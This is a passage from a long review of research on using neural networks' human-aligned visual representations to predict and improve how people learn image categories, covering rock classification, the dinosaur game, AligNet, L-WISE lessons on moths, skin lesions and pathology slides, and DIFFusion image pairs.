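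Pumice is one of those types, because it is full of holes. In the original judgements, people compared rocks in general, and holes did not emerge as a dimension of the space. Nosofsky and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2017, before the learning experiments showed it. A feature that people ignore when judging how alike two rocks are may become obvious when they have to tell pumice from everything else.

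Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2020), in *Search for the Missing Dimensions*, therefore set out to add what was missing. In Sanders and Nosofsky's version for the 120 rocks, there are five extra features:

| Extra feature | Typical rock |
|---|---|
| Holes | Pumice |
| Physical layers | Slate |
| Smooth, shell-shaped fractures | Obsidian |
| Larger fragments set in fine-grained rock | Andesite |
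| Bands of dark crystals | Pegmatite |

People rated each picture for these features or said whether they were present. The model then added the differences to the distance between rocks:

distance² = (sum of squared differences on the original eight dimensions) + (weighted sum of squared differences on the five extra features)

A flexible curve first converted the ratings. In earlier fits, this curve had behaved much like a switch. A rock counted as having the feature if its rating was above a certain level, and the converted value dropped sharply below that level.

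Suppose that a new piece of pumice lies at a distance of 1 from a known pumice and 1.2 from a known rhyolite, another volcanic rock, and that c is 1. The model predicts that the learner will say "pumice" only 55 per cent of the time. If similarity falls half as steeply with distance within a category, this rises to 67 per cent. If we instead keep the single constant and add a feature for holes that separates the new pumice from the rhyolite by 2, the distance between them becomes the square root of 1.2² + 2², or 2.33, and the forecast rises to 79 per cent. Unlike the two-constant correction, the extra feature helps only where rocks differ in their holes.

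On the real data, the five features raised R² from 0.897 to 0.936 and lowered BIC from 9,016 to 6,994. That is a large improvement even after BIC's penalty for using 14 parameters instead of one. The forecasts rose most clearly for rocks with distinctive features, such as obsidian, pumice and slate.

When trained networks supplied all 13 values for each rock, the gain was smaller. R² rose from 0.882 to 0.906, and BIC fell from 11,553 to 9,888. By BIC, the networks' 13 values still gave worse forecasts than the eight original dimensions taken from people's judgements. The networks were trained on few rocks with holes or shell-shaped fractures, which probably made those features hard for them to learn.

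Nosofsky and colleagues found that people's ratings of a long list of the rocks' features predicted both similarity and learning much less well than similarity judgements did. Sanders and Nosofsky suggest that people may find it hard to rate one feature separately from others that interact with it. The two kinds of data seem to work best together, with similarity judgements providing most of the space and ratings adding the details that matter for the task.

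More recently, Nosofsky, Ehinger and Osth (2025) tested a model of memory for rock pictures in which two pictures are still more similar if they share a very noticeable feature. Their participants had to recognise which pictures they had seen before, so the study doesn't show whether the model would improve a lesson.

Features missing from a machine teacher's representation distort its plans in a predictable direction. This reverses the situation in Haug and colleagues' theory of teaching risk, where the learner lacks features that the teacher has. A teacher without a "holes" dimension would overestimate how hard pumice is to learn, and might use examples on it that learners needed for granite and diorite. Attention weights can't correct this, because they only stretch or shrink dimensions already in the space.

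Part of the appeal of similarity judgements is that they could forecast learning before anyone has been taught. But it took the results of teaching to show how much the rock space lacked, which reduces that advantage. Even with the five extra features, the model tends to underestimate how often people are right. Sanders and Nosofsky expect that adding stripes as a feature would help with gneiss and migmatite, two banded rocks. In a new subject, a teacher could start with general judgements, teach a small group, and look for categories that people learn much more easily than the space predicts.

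## Which networks' features predict how people learn?

The rock studies compared a human similarity space with one standard network, ResNet50. A machine teacher can use features from many other networks, which differ in size, training images and training objective. Demircan and colleagues used the game they invented, with the two cartoon dinosaurs, to find out which of 86 networks best predicts what human learners do.

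### Two tasks in which no picture came back

In the dinosaur game, 91 people each saw 120 photographs of objects, one at a time, and chose which of two dinosaurs should get each object. They knew only that the dinosaurs never liked the same gifts. For some people, the hidden rule depended on how metallic the object was; for others, it depended on how closely the object related to food or animals. After each choice, they saw whether they had been right. No photograph appeared twice, so nobody could succeed by memorising answers.

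In a second task, 82 people chose between two photographs in each of 60 rounds and then saw how many points, from 0 to 100, each photograph had been worth. For each person, the points again depended on one of the same three features.

People beat chance very early in both tasks. This result excludes anyone who scored below 50 per cent (7 of 98 people in the first task and 17 of 99 in the second).

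### From a network's features to a predicted choice

The researchers ran each photograph through a network and kept the numbers from one of its last layers as the photograph's features. To predict a participant's 50th choice, they trained a simple classifier on the 49 pictures the person had already seen and their correct answers. The classifier gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability for each dinosaur. They computed these probabilities for the 50th picture, then retrained the classifier on all 50 pictures to predict the 51st choice, and so on.

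The classifier learns from the feedback the participant received. The participant's own choices are used only at the last step, when the researchers estimate how closely each participant followed the classifier's probabilities. So the classifier is a simulated learner, and the network's features determine how it generalises. In the earlier example, it would group the lime with the banana if the features stress kind, or with the lizard if they stress colour. The participant's own grouping is evidence for the features that predict it.

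The score, McFadden's R², is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A model that always gave 70 per cent probability to the option the person chose would score 0.49, and one that always gave it 60 per cent would score 0.26.

### Networks trained on captioned pictures did best

All but one of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than chance. The best were versions of CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions. They ranked in the top seven places for the dinosaur game and the top six for the points task.

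In the dinosaur game, 16 networks, 14 of them versions of CLIP, predicted people better than the features the researchers used to build the task. Those features fit the task as well as any could, so predicting people must take more than a good fit to the task. A good model of people should also make the same mistakes they do. Demircan and colleagues show several trials on which a participant and all the CLIP models chose the same wrong answer, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

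They also looked for properties that went with good prediction, pooling the two tasks.

| Property of the network | Correlation with prediction of people's choices |
|---|---|
| Similarity of its features to the task's own features | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of adjustable weights | 0.48 |
| How clearly it separates classes of object | 0.29 |
| Number of dimensions its features really need | −0.32 |

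The strongest correlation is with task fit, measured by CKA. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because most participants learned the rule reasonably well, so a classifier that also learns it will often agree with them even if it resembles them in no other way. If a person and a classifier are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 68 per cent of trials. If the classifier is right only 60 per cent of the time, they agree on 56 per cent.

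The properties in the table also go together, since the CLIP models had the most training data. To separate them, the researchers turned to a set of networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures with different training goals. Networks trained to match pictures with captions predicted people better than networks of the same size trained only to recognise altered copies of a picture. Yet the second group had the higher task fit, the clearer classes and the lower dimensionality. All three properties pointed the wrong way, so none of them can explain CLIP's lead. (Captions do carry information that pictures alone lack, and this may be the explanation.)

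### Networks made more human-like on purpose

If alignment makes a network's features predict learning, raising the network's alignment should improve those predictions. Demircan and colleagues tested this with three existing methods of raising alignment, comparing each adjusted network with an unadjusted one that had the same design and training data.

Harmonization trains a network to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. DreamSim adjusts a network to match people's similarity judgements of computer-generated pictures. The third method, gLocal, adjusts the broad layout of a network's feature space to match people's odd-one-out judgements, while keeping images that were already close together near each other.

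Harmonization and gLocal improved the predictions of some networks but not others, and DreamSim made predictions worse. The result for gLocal is the most informative because gLocal had an advantage. It had learned from odd-one-out judgements of the THINGS pictures, and the hidden rules of both tasks came from features inferred from the same kind of judgements.

Harmonization and gLocal did raise the classifier's accuracy on the task, on average. Features that helped the classifier learn the rule therefore did not always improve predictions of how people learned it.

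This counts against the idea that any increase in alignment brings a network closer to human learners, but the test may be rather insensitive to the kind of mismatch that spoils a short lesson. The classifier learns its own weights, so it can make up for a feature that the network has shrunk. However, it is penalized for large weights, and a feature shrunk to a third of its size needs a weight three times as large, which makes the penalty nine times as large. This penalty matters after two or three examples and much less after a hundred. A learner who has seen one example per category, as in GRADE, cannot adjust this way.

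### Why one alignment score cannot stand for another

The researchers also checked whether networks that did well on other measures of alignment did well on theirs.

| Other measure of alignment | Correlation with prediction of learners' choices |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices, after fitting the features to people's judgements | 0.61 |
| Odd-one-out choices, with the features as they are | 0.54 |
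| Similarity ratings of animals, fruits and vegetables | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between two similar images | None |
| Agreement on which parts of an image matter | −0.48 |

The two highest figures are only moderate, even though the learning tasks used the same pictures as the odd-one-out task and took their rules from odd-one-out judgements. The link could easily be weaker in a new subject area. The negative correlation covers only networks trained to name ImageNet categories, because the measure requires that kind of network. Among these, the networks that relied on the same parts of a picture as people did tended to be worse at predicting what people learned.

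Ahlert and colleagues found something similar when they compared 69 measures. Agreement about which parts of an image matter did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures they compared it with. Averaging many measures does not solve the problem either, because the two networks at the top of the combined ranking were only 71st and 75th on the measures based on brain recordings.

Part of the reason is that the tests measure different distinctions. Suppose odd-one-out triplets are drawn at random from a set of objects that falls into ten equally large groups, such as animals, tools and vehicles. All three objects come from different groups in 72 per cent of triplets, exactly two share a group in 27 per cent, and all three share a group in only 1 per cent. A network could therefore fail to tell apart objects within a group and still score almost as well on this test, but a lesson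 on bird species would consist entirely of such within-group distinctions.

Broad distinctions may matter more for another purpose, helping people understand a network's features. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people understand the features inside six image networks. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it responded, then clicked on the place in a new picture where they thought it would respond. This is somewhat like learning a category from examples. Across the six networks, scores on this task correlated at 0.84 with the networks' agreement with people on odd-one-out choices among varied objects. Scores did not correlate significantly with agreement on fine-grained similarity or on where to look.

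The comparison covers only six networks, and the correlation was weaker (0.71) and not significant on a second dataset of broad judgements. Still, people scored 79.7 on CLIP's features and 86 on those of an ordinary image-labelling network of the same size. The kind of network that best predicted learners' choices in the dinosaur game was not the one whose features people found easiest to understand.

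### AligNet

The methods that Demircan and colleagues tested are now a few years old. The most ambitious later method is AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, AligNet uses a modest set of them to generate a far larger set of artificial judgements.

It starts with one network, SigLIP, which is related to CLIP. It stretches and rotates the network's feature space to fit people's odd-one-out choices on the 1,854 THINGS images, including how unsure people were. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44 to 62 per cent, out of an expected maximum of about 67 per cent.

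The adjusted network then sorts the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters. From these, the researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and had the network judge them. Its judgement is a set of probabilities:

P(a and b are the most similar pair) = exp(similarity(a, b)) ÷ (sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs)

If the similarities were 2 for the lizard and the dog, 1 for the lizard and the lime and 0 for the dog and the lime, the probabilities would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Finally, the researchers trained other networks until their own probabilities came close to these, with a penalty for drifting too far from their original state. (Muttenthaler and colleagues call the first network the "teacher", but its pupils are other networks.)

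The gains were largest when the three pictures came from very different categories. On those triplets, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time, the AligNet versions 66 to 69 per cent, and individual people 62 per cent. The gains were smaller on triplets from within one category. The AligNet networks were also uncertain about the same triplets that people took longer over, which was hardly true of the original networks.

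Given one labelled picture per class, the adjusted networks also learned to classify new pictures more accurately than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons. They did better on unusual pictures too. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) separately compared nine AligNet networks with the originals. The AligNet networks matched people's odd-one-out choices on 57.9 per cent of triplets, against 48.0 per cent for the originals, and better predicted activity in a high-level visual area of the brain.

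Muttenthaler and colleagues analysed new judgements from 473 people, who only picked the odd one out. None of this work involved people learning anything. Since gLocal also improved agreement with such judgements without reliably predicting learners better, we can't assume that AligNet would predict them better.

### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed position, which Muttenthaler and colleagues list among its limits. People's judgements change with context, as they did for chrome and moonstone. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A fixed similarity space paired the canoe with the cart and made the dog the odd one out. With a picture of a deer as context, a person paired the dog with the cart, which has an animal in it, and made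 the canoe the odd one out.

Their model computes the similarity of pictures i and j in the context of picture c as

similarity(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted features of the two pictures and A(c) is a table of weights that a small network works out from the context picture. It does the same job as the attention weights in Nosofsky's model, except that it can stretch the space in any direction. The table gives the share of odd-one-out choices that each version predicted correctly.

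| Network | Original features | Fitted, without context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Including context in the model adds seven to ten points in every case. AligNet then makes almost no difference to SigLIP, but it still adds 13 points to ViT, a network trained only to label images.

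The gain is probably inflated. The data came from displays like Roads and Mozer's, in which people pick, from eight pictures, the two most like a central one. Born and colleagues turned each answer into triplets by adding one rejected picture to the two chosen ones and counting it as the odd one out. The correct answer is therefore the picture the person found less like the context, and a model given the context can use this without learning how the other two relate. Born and colleagues acknowledge the assumption behind the conversion. They used existing judgements and did not test learning, but the idea matters for teaching because the examples already shown in a lesson form a context, and may change which features the learner attends to in the next one.

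### A human-like space from eight labels

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, raised networks' alignment with people without fitting anything to human judgements. They took an existing network's features for the ImageNet pictures, found the three directions in which the pictures vary most, and cut each at its midpoint to sort the pictures into eight broad classes. They then trained networks from scratch to tell only these eight classes apart.

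The resulting spaces matched human similarity judgements of the THINGS objects better than those of the same network trained on the usual 1,000 categories, and better than those of every large model in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on 10,000 pictures with a few broad labels gave a better match than training on about a million pictures with the 1,000 categories. Training on eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also gave a better match than training on the 1,000 categories.

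This study also collected no new human data and tested no learners. Its result is a reason for caution about the measure, because a score based on all pairs, like a test on random triplets, mostly depends on getting the broad groups right. Nothing in the training requires an eight-class network to distinguish two species of sparrow, and Mehta and Bonner say that recognising fine categories must take further learning. A teacher that picked its network by this score might get one that separates birds from boats very well but can't choose good examples of either sparrow.

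### Training networks to learn quickly

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) did go back to human learners, reusing the choices of the same 91 and 82 people. They suspected that human representations take the form they do because people constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples, so they trained networks to do the same.

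The researchers took the features of four image networks and trained an add-on to solve thousands of short learning tasks. In each task, the add-on had to work out a hidden concept, such as small animals or items of fabric, from a series of pictures with feedback. The concepts came from inside a CLIP network, and no human data went into the training. The add-on learned a new way to weight and combine the original features, and they tested the resulting features by themselves.

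The reshaped features predicted people's choices in the dinosaur game better for all four networks. They improved predictions on the points task for two networks but made no meaningful difference for SigLIP2 and CLIP. They also agreed better with people's odd-one-out judgements for all four, including the two that showed no gain on the points task. A control network that was trained on the same concepts, but never had to infer which one applied, usually did worse.

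This is the best evidence so far that changing a network's representational space can bring it closer to human learners. However, the change may work by making the network's features fit the task better. Training on thousands of everyday concepts would probably sharpen features such as "animal" and "food", which are the rules the participants were learning.

### Children and networks learning the same categories

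In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught the same invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small image network. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. The learner saw six pairs of objects, with one, three or all six pairs labelled, and then had to pick out new members of the category.

The study reports strong effects of "perceptual alignment", which here means how easily a learner can match up the two objects in a pair, not whether the child and the network represent things alike. In a well-aligned pair that contrasts large with small, for instance, the objects differ only in size. The table shows the average share correct when all six pairs had labels.

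| Category defined by | Children, well-matched pairs | Children, poorly matched pairs | Network, well-matched pairs | Network, poorly matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100% | 48% | 90% | 100% |
| Shape | 96% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 82% | 90% | 93% |

With poorly matched pairs, size was the hardest feature for the children and the easiest for the network. If that network were choosing examples to teach size, it would have no reason to match the pairs carefully, even though the children would need well-matched pairs.

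The children and the network learned under somewhat different conditions. On unlabelled pairs, the children heard only "Look at these!", while the network's training included whether the two objects belonged together. The network also had no earlier training, so one already trained on many photographs might behave differently. The researchers chose all the pairs, so the study doesn't show how well a network would teach.

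### From predicting choices to choosing examples

The same is true of the other work in this section. A network whose features predict learners well looks like a good basis for a teacher, but predicting how people learn differs from teaching them in two ways.

The network that best predicts people's choices may not represent things as they do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million odd-one-out choices. They then used each network in turn to generate artificial choices, with a realistic amount of noise, and checked which of the 20 predicted these best after fresh fitting. Even with millions of choices, the network that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't transfer directly to the dinosaur game, because their procedure adjusts the features to the choices themselves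 and the game does not. But a classifier reweights the features in the game too, so quite different feature spaces could make similar predictions.

The other gap is that a teacher needs to predict the results of whole lessons. Suppose it chooses among 100 lessons whose true results have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that results and forecasts both follow a bell curve. With perfect forecasts, it could expect to pick a lesson about 12.5 points better than average. If its forecasts correlated at only 0.3 with the true results, it could expect 30 per cent of that gain, or just under 4 points. The dinosaur game doesn't measure this correlation. It tests how well a network predicts single choices after a random series of pictures, rather than after pictures a network selected for teaching.

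## Can a human-aligned network help people learn moths, skin lesions and tissue samples?

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a network to plan people's lessons as well as to predict their choices. The method, logit-weighted image selection and enhancement, picks images that people should find easy to recognise and alters them to make them easier still. People who learned this way did better on ordinary images afterwards. But nobody in the study learned from a less human-like network, so it is still unclear how much of the gain came from alignment.

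### A network's score as a measure of difficulty

L-WISE uses a robust network. Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can often change the label that an ordinary image network gives. To make a network robust, researchers make such changes to the training images and train the network to give the correct label anyway. The network then has to rely less on patterns that people can't see, and Talbot and colleagues call it aligned with people in this sense.

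An image network computes a score, called a logit, for each category and answers with the category that scores highest. Talbot and colleagues use the score for the true category to measure how easy an image is. They tested this by showing people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. The higher the network's score, the more often people named the animal correctly. When one trial that someone got right is compared with one that someone got wrong, the correct trial has the higher score about 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

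This score predicted people's errors better than several earlier measures of difficulty, even when those measures were combined. It also did much better than the same score from an ordinary network. High accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason, because when Talbot and colleagues tested copies of the robust network saved at different stages of training, its predictions of people's errors stopped improving long before its own labelling did.

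### Making an image easier

The same score can guide changes to an image. The program looks for the change δ that maximises

L(true category) − a × (average of L over the other categories), with ‖δ‖ < ε

where L is the network's score for the altered image and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The budget ε limits the size of the change. The constant a was 0 for the animals and 1 in the learning experiments, where a good change therefore had to lower the scores of the rival categories as well. Suppose an image scores 3 for its true category and 2, 1 and 0 for three others. With a at 1, the objective is 3 − 1, or 2. A change that raised the first score to 4 and lowered the average of the others to 0.5 would bring it to 3.5.

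At each step, the program changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective fastest, then scales the total change back if it exceeds the budget. The learning experiments used a budget of at most 8. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in one of their images, would alter each value by about 2 per cent of its full range.

In the animal task, image changes within a budget of 20 raised people's accuracy from 75 to 84 per cent. Standard tools for adjusting light and contrast made no significant difference, even though they changed the pixels more. Changes computed with an ordinary network had a negligible effect.

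On one moth, the program enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. On a melanoma, it seemed to strengthen the irregular border and the variety of colours. These changes exaggerate the features themselves, whereas EXPLAIN's heatmaps showed where to look.

### The lessons and their results

The lesson has eight blocks of 16 images. The program ranks the images within each category from easiest to hardest, and each block draws at random from those below a certain percentile of difficulty.

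| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest percentile allowed | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Budget for changes (ε) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Talbot and colleagues recruited 521 people online across all their experiments. Some learned to tell apart four similar species of moth, others four kinds of skin lesion, and others two kinds of growth in the colon. For each task, the researchers first trained the robust network further on images of that kind. Learners guessed the category of each of the 128 training images and then saw the right answer. The moths and skin lesions had made-up labels such as "Ajax" and "Leda", so that nobody could rely on knowing the real names. The test had 40 new, unaltered images, chosen at random. A control group practiced the same amount on randomly chosen, unaltered images. Most groups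 had about 30 people.

| Task | Guessing | Control group | L-WISE | Gain in points | Gain relative to the control group's margin above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 13 | 58% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 9 | 72% |
| Colon tissue | 50% | 64% | 68% | about 4.5 | 33% |

(The accuracies for colon tissue are averages over the two categories, which were equally common.)

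The headline gain of 33 to 72 per cent comes from the last column. On the skin lesions, the control group scored 13 percentage points above guessing and the L-WISE group scored 22. That is a large relative improvement, but the L-WISE group still got more than half of the lesions wrong. All three gains were statistically significant, though the evidence was weaker for colon tissue (p = 0.023).

The L-WISE groups also finished their training 20 to 23 per cent sooner, probably because people answer more quickly when images are easy. Six of the nine people who left the moth task partway through were in the control group. If most of those who left were struggling, the control group's average is slightly too high and the true gain is slightly larger than the table shows.

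### Which part of the lesson helped?

Talbot and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on moths and skin lesions. In two further conditions, they shuffled the images from the first six blocks, which removed the trend from easy to hard but kept the same kind of material.

| Lesson | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 38% |
| Altered images, changes shrinking over time | 58% | 45% |
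| Altered images, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easy images first | 49% | 44% |
| Easy images, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Surprisingly, the shuffled easy images worked at least as well as images selected the same way but shown from easy to hard, and significantly better on the moths. Having easier images overall apparently helped. By the schedule's percentiles, the average training image in these groups was at about the 30th percentile of difficulty, compared with the 50th for the control group.

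People learned less from the altered images when they were shuffled, perhaps because learners need a gradual return to unaltered images. The full method had the highest scores, but it was not significantly better than either the altered images in order or the shuffled easy images. Altering images and choosing easy ones may help in much the same way, since both make the relevant features clearer.

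### When does order matter?

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from putting simple material first. Participants classified eight cartoon bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. All 207 participants in the first experiment saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but the exceptions came mostly late for some, mostly early for others, and evenly throughout for the rest.

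By the final test, 65 per cent of those who had seen the exceptions late were following the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44 per cent of those who had seen an even mixture and 19 per cent of those who had seen the exceptions early. The last training block contained the most exceptions for the late group and none for the early group, so recent practice may explain some of the difference. When Rubruck and colleagues added an identical final block for all simulated learners, the benefit of late exceptions shrank but remained.

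They explain the benefit by how learners represent the bugs. Someone who has found a simple rule stops using the other features and then finds it hard to start again. Gradually increasing the exceptions helps people use those features again. If so, the benefit should be larger for people who have just practised ignoring features. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, some first learned a rule about one feature and others a rule that combined two. Gradual exceptions raised the share who ended training with the full solution from 42 to 79 per cent in the one-feature group and from 51 to 73 per cent in the two-feature group.

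This may explain why order mattered so little for L-WISE's easy images. The late bugs contradicted the rule that learners could get from the early ones. But a moth with a low score may be blurred or have faint markings and still fit the learner's current rule. A network's score does not distinguish these two kinds of difficulty. To use order well, a teacher would need to know which images the learner's current rule gets wrong.

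### Did alignment cause the gain?

The control group in L-WISE learned from random images. The comparison therefore shows that lessons planned with a robust network beat unplanned ones, but not whether they beat lessons in which an ordinary network was used to choose and alter the images.

The appendix compares several networks, but only on how well they predict difficulty and how much their changes help people recognise animals in briefly flashed images. These results make it quite likely that the altered images need a robust network. If an ordinary network's changes don't help people recognise a dog, they are unlikely to help people learn to identify moths.

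The case for a human-aligned network is weaker when it is used only to choose easy images. Any reasonable measure of difficulty might be enough, including a less accurate one from an ordinary network or the error rates of earlier students. Easy images alone raised scores about as much as altered images did, so teaching without an aligned network might achieve much of the gain.

Robustness is also only one way a network can resemble people. Talbot and colleagues did not measure whether their networks and their learners agreed on which moths look alike, so the study has no alignment score to compare with the amount learned. It also lacks a control that would be simple to add, which is an ordinary network with the same design and further training, tested using the same two schedules and about 30 more learners for each task.

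Talbot (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes L-WISE. In the abstract, Talbot calls a model's alignment with human cognition "the key determinant" of its usefulness for education. The final chapter treats this link as an open question, which fits the evidence better because none of the thesis's experiments on learning compares two networks as teachers.

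### When the images look too alike

Changing images to raise a network's score can make a category look more uniform than it is. When large changes were allowed, images of harmless moles all turned into smooth, even blobs. The blobs contrast sharply with melanoma, but real harmless moles vary a lot, and a learner who expects a smooth blob might mistake an ordinary irregular mole for cancer.

An early trial on skin lesions began with a budget of 20 instead of 8 and used altered images without selecting easy ones. Participants' accuracy fell suddenly once the altered images stopped, and they did not do significantly better than the control group on the test. Talbot and colleagues suspect that participants had learned exaggerated features and then could not find the subtler real ones.

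The program can even add things that were never there. In one altered photograph, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground.

Selecting easy images carries a similar risk, because the highest-scoring images may all show one variety within a category. The skin-lesion photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, and melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. A network trained on these photographs could favour images of pale skin and alter others to look more like them. Learners would then pick up the same bias, and a test drawn from the same collection would not reveal it.

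L-WISE partly guards against too narrow a selection by ending with 32 unaltered images from the full range of difficulty.

### Trainee pathologists

The thesis also reports a trial with first-year pathology residents, doctors who are learning to diagnose disease from tissue. They practised classifying prostate samples as benign or malignant, and breast samples as benign, atypical or malignant. Each lesson had 96 cases, each shown in four images at different magnifications.

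Talbot changed the method in three ways. The difficulty limit rose only to the 60th percentile. The altered images appeared only after the resident had answered, and the resident could then switch between the original and the exaggerated version. The program made each change in one large step instead of many small ones. A single large step mostly strengthens patterns already in the image and is less likely to create new ones.

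Of the 153 residents who enrolled, 121 completed enough to enter the main analysis.

| Test | Ordinary practice | Assisted practice | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, straight after training | 69.7% | 74.3% | 0.01 |
| Prostate, two weeks later | 66.4% | 68.9% | 0.63 |
| Breast, straight after training | 58.4% | 59.8% | 1.00 |
| Breast, two weeks later | 53.2% | 58.6% | 0.02 |

All four differences favour the assisted group, but only two are significant, and they appear at different times for the two tissues. Talbot suggests that the breast task was hard enough for the help to produce slower but more lasting learning. That is possible, but Talbot offered this explanation after seeing the results. It is safer to conclude that the help has a small benefit, perhaps two to five points.

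After two months, the assisted group was still ahead on prostate samples, with 66.5 per cent against 61.8. By then, however, it had received a second training session that the other group had not, so this difference is weak evidence about the method.

Another experiment tested the two parts of the method separately and together, using the prostate task and 446 people without medical training. Choosing easy images improved accuracy mainly on easy test cases. Exaggerating features improved it mainly on hard ones, but that advantage disappeared when people had both kinds of help. Talbot attributes this to the difficulty limit, which removed the images where exaggeration would have been useful, since easy images already show their features clearly. Combining the two might help more in a lesson that continued to the hardest images.

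### Lessons optimised on simulated learners

L-WISE's schedules were informed guesses. In another chapter, Talbot had a program search for a good lesson by trying out candidates on simulated learners. Each learner sees an image as the list of features x that a robust network computes, and has a list of weights w for each category. It chooses the category with the largest w · x and then updates the weights for that category:

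new w = w + η × r × s × x, where s = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r × w · x))

Here r is 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and η is the learning rate. A right answer moves the weights towards the image and a wrong one moves them away. The factor s makes the move larger when the result is more surprising.

The program started with 500 random sequences of 96 skin-lesion images and scored each by the average accuracy of 50 simulated learners. It then recombined and slightly altered the best sequences, and repeated this for 100 generations. The winning sequences raised the simulated learners' accuracy on new images from 50 to 64 per cent.

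Talbot then taught 70 people. Those who saw a winning sequence scored 43.9 per cent on the test, against 36.8 per cent for those who saw random sequences (p = 0.01), and finished training sooner. The gain in test scores was about half of what the simulation had shown. But everyone in the first group saw the same sequence, so the result is limited evidence that the search reliably finds good ones.

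The winning sequences contained easier images than random ones and became harder towards the end, although the search did not require either. In the simulated learners, reversing a winning sequence harmed learning less than half as much as replacing all its images. This agrees with the L-WISE result that the choice of images matters more than their order.

Talbot again tried only one network's features with this kind of learner. A different simulated learner, which tests simple verbal rules one at a time, benefited from different lessons. Across 1,000 random sequences of colon images, how well a sequence taught one learner was unrelated to how well it taught the other.

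### Pairs of images that differ only in category

L-WISE makes an image a clearer example of its own category. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to turn an image into an example of another category while changing as little else as possible. For example, a monarch butterfly becomes a viceroy, a very similar species, with the same position and background but a dark line across its wings.

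The method begins with the list of numbers c that a CLIP network computes for the image, and shifts it:

new c = c + w × (average c of the target category − average c of the original category)

where w sets the strength of the shift. An image generator that builds pictures out of random noise then produces the new version. To preserve the rest of the picture, the program first works out which noise would have produced the original, and reuses it.

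Chiquier and colleagues tested this on the two butterflies and on simulated images of black holes under two physical models. They compared three groups of ten people, who studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group studied ordinary images. Another watched original images change into versions generated by DIFFusion, and the third watched them change into versions generated by the best rival method.

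| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Pairs from the rival method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Pairs from DIFFusion | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The gains over ordinary images are large but imprecise, because so few people took part. The 95 per cent intervals run from about 2 to 22 points for the black holes and from 9 to 43 for the butterflies. The rival method produced no gain, which shows that watching one image turn into another isn't enough. The change has to bring out the features that separate the categories.

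This comparison does not isolate the effect of the representation either, because the rival method generated and edited the images differently. CLIP's similarity to people may therefore not explain the result, even though CLIP networks best predicted learners' choices in the dinosaur game.

The simple subtraction of averages also captures anything else that differs between two sets of photographs. When Chiquier and colleagues turned photographs of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the background changed more than the plant. A learner who studied those pairs might learn to recognise the habitat instead of the grass.

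## What else must the teacher get right about the learner?

A machine teacher that shares its learner's similarity space must still predict what the learner will do with its examples. The learner's response depends partly on how much the learner remembers and why the learner thinks the teacher chose those examples.

### Learners who recall only a few examples

The exemplar model uses every stored example each time it classifies an item, but people may recall only a few. In a study quoted by Bownds (2013) in *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes*, Giguère and Love argue that recalling so few limits how well people can learn anything uncertain, however long they train.

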